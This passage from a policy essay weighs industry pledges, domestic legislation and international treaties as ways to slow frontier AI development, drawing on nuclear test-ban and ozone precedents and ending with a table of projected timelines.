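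Pledges tend to fail when rivals stop trusting one another. The three nuclear powers voluntarily stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing with almost no warning, and the United States followed two weeks later. By the end of October the Soviets had exploded the largest bomb in history. AI companies face the same pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that none of them can slow down alone without losing ground to rivals.

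In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to any self-regulation by the industry, noting that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Mowshowitz, argues that by racing to lead on safety, Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Even supporters disagree about what a slowdown means. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse but would not slow a company that uses its unreleased models to build better ones.

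Legislation addresses much of this criticism, because no company has to trust its competitors to keep a promise. American law would apply to most of the leading developers, and no foreign government could block it.

But national rules do not necessarily lead to a treaty. The Pentagon has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, yet the United States voted against treaty negotiations in 2026. A government satisfied with its own rules may see no need for shared ones. In the ozone case, American industry wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits, and American AI companies may want that too. But according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's state-run Global Times has already called Amodei's plan an attempt to exclude China from global AI governance.

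### How soon could they take effect?

The table applies the speed of earlier agreements to work that begins on 1 January 2027.

| Precedent | Time to an agreed text | Time until it took effect | Equivalent date for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (Moscow talks only) | 10 days | 87 days | March 2027 |
| California's frontier AI law | 9 months | 12 months | End of 2027 |
| Montreal Protocol | 9 months | 25 months | February 2029 |
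| Iran nuclear deal (from the interim agreement) | 20 months | 26 months | February 2029 |
| Comprehensive test ban | 32 months | Still not in force | Text in September 2029 |

These dates are optimistic because the timelines behind them leave out earlier negotiations. Nearly five years of talks came before the Moscow meeting, and governments spent more than three years on the Vienna Convention before they turned to the protocol. The United States and China have much less shared work on AI to build on. A federal law could also take far longer than California's.

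The gap between the end of 2027 and early 2029 is short enough for faster agreements to give negotiators time to finish slower ones. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to make their models safer. Negotiators would need about as much extra time to finish a treaty at Montreal's pace. A domestic limit on how fast companies develop AI could give them that time, as long as American lawmakers believed that China would not use the delay to overtake the United States. This is why Amodei wants chip controls alongside the talks, although the same controls give China a reason to distrust the offer.
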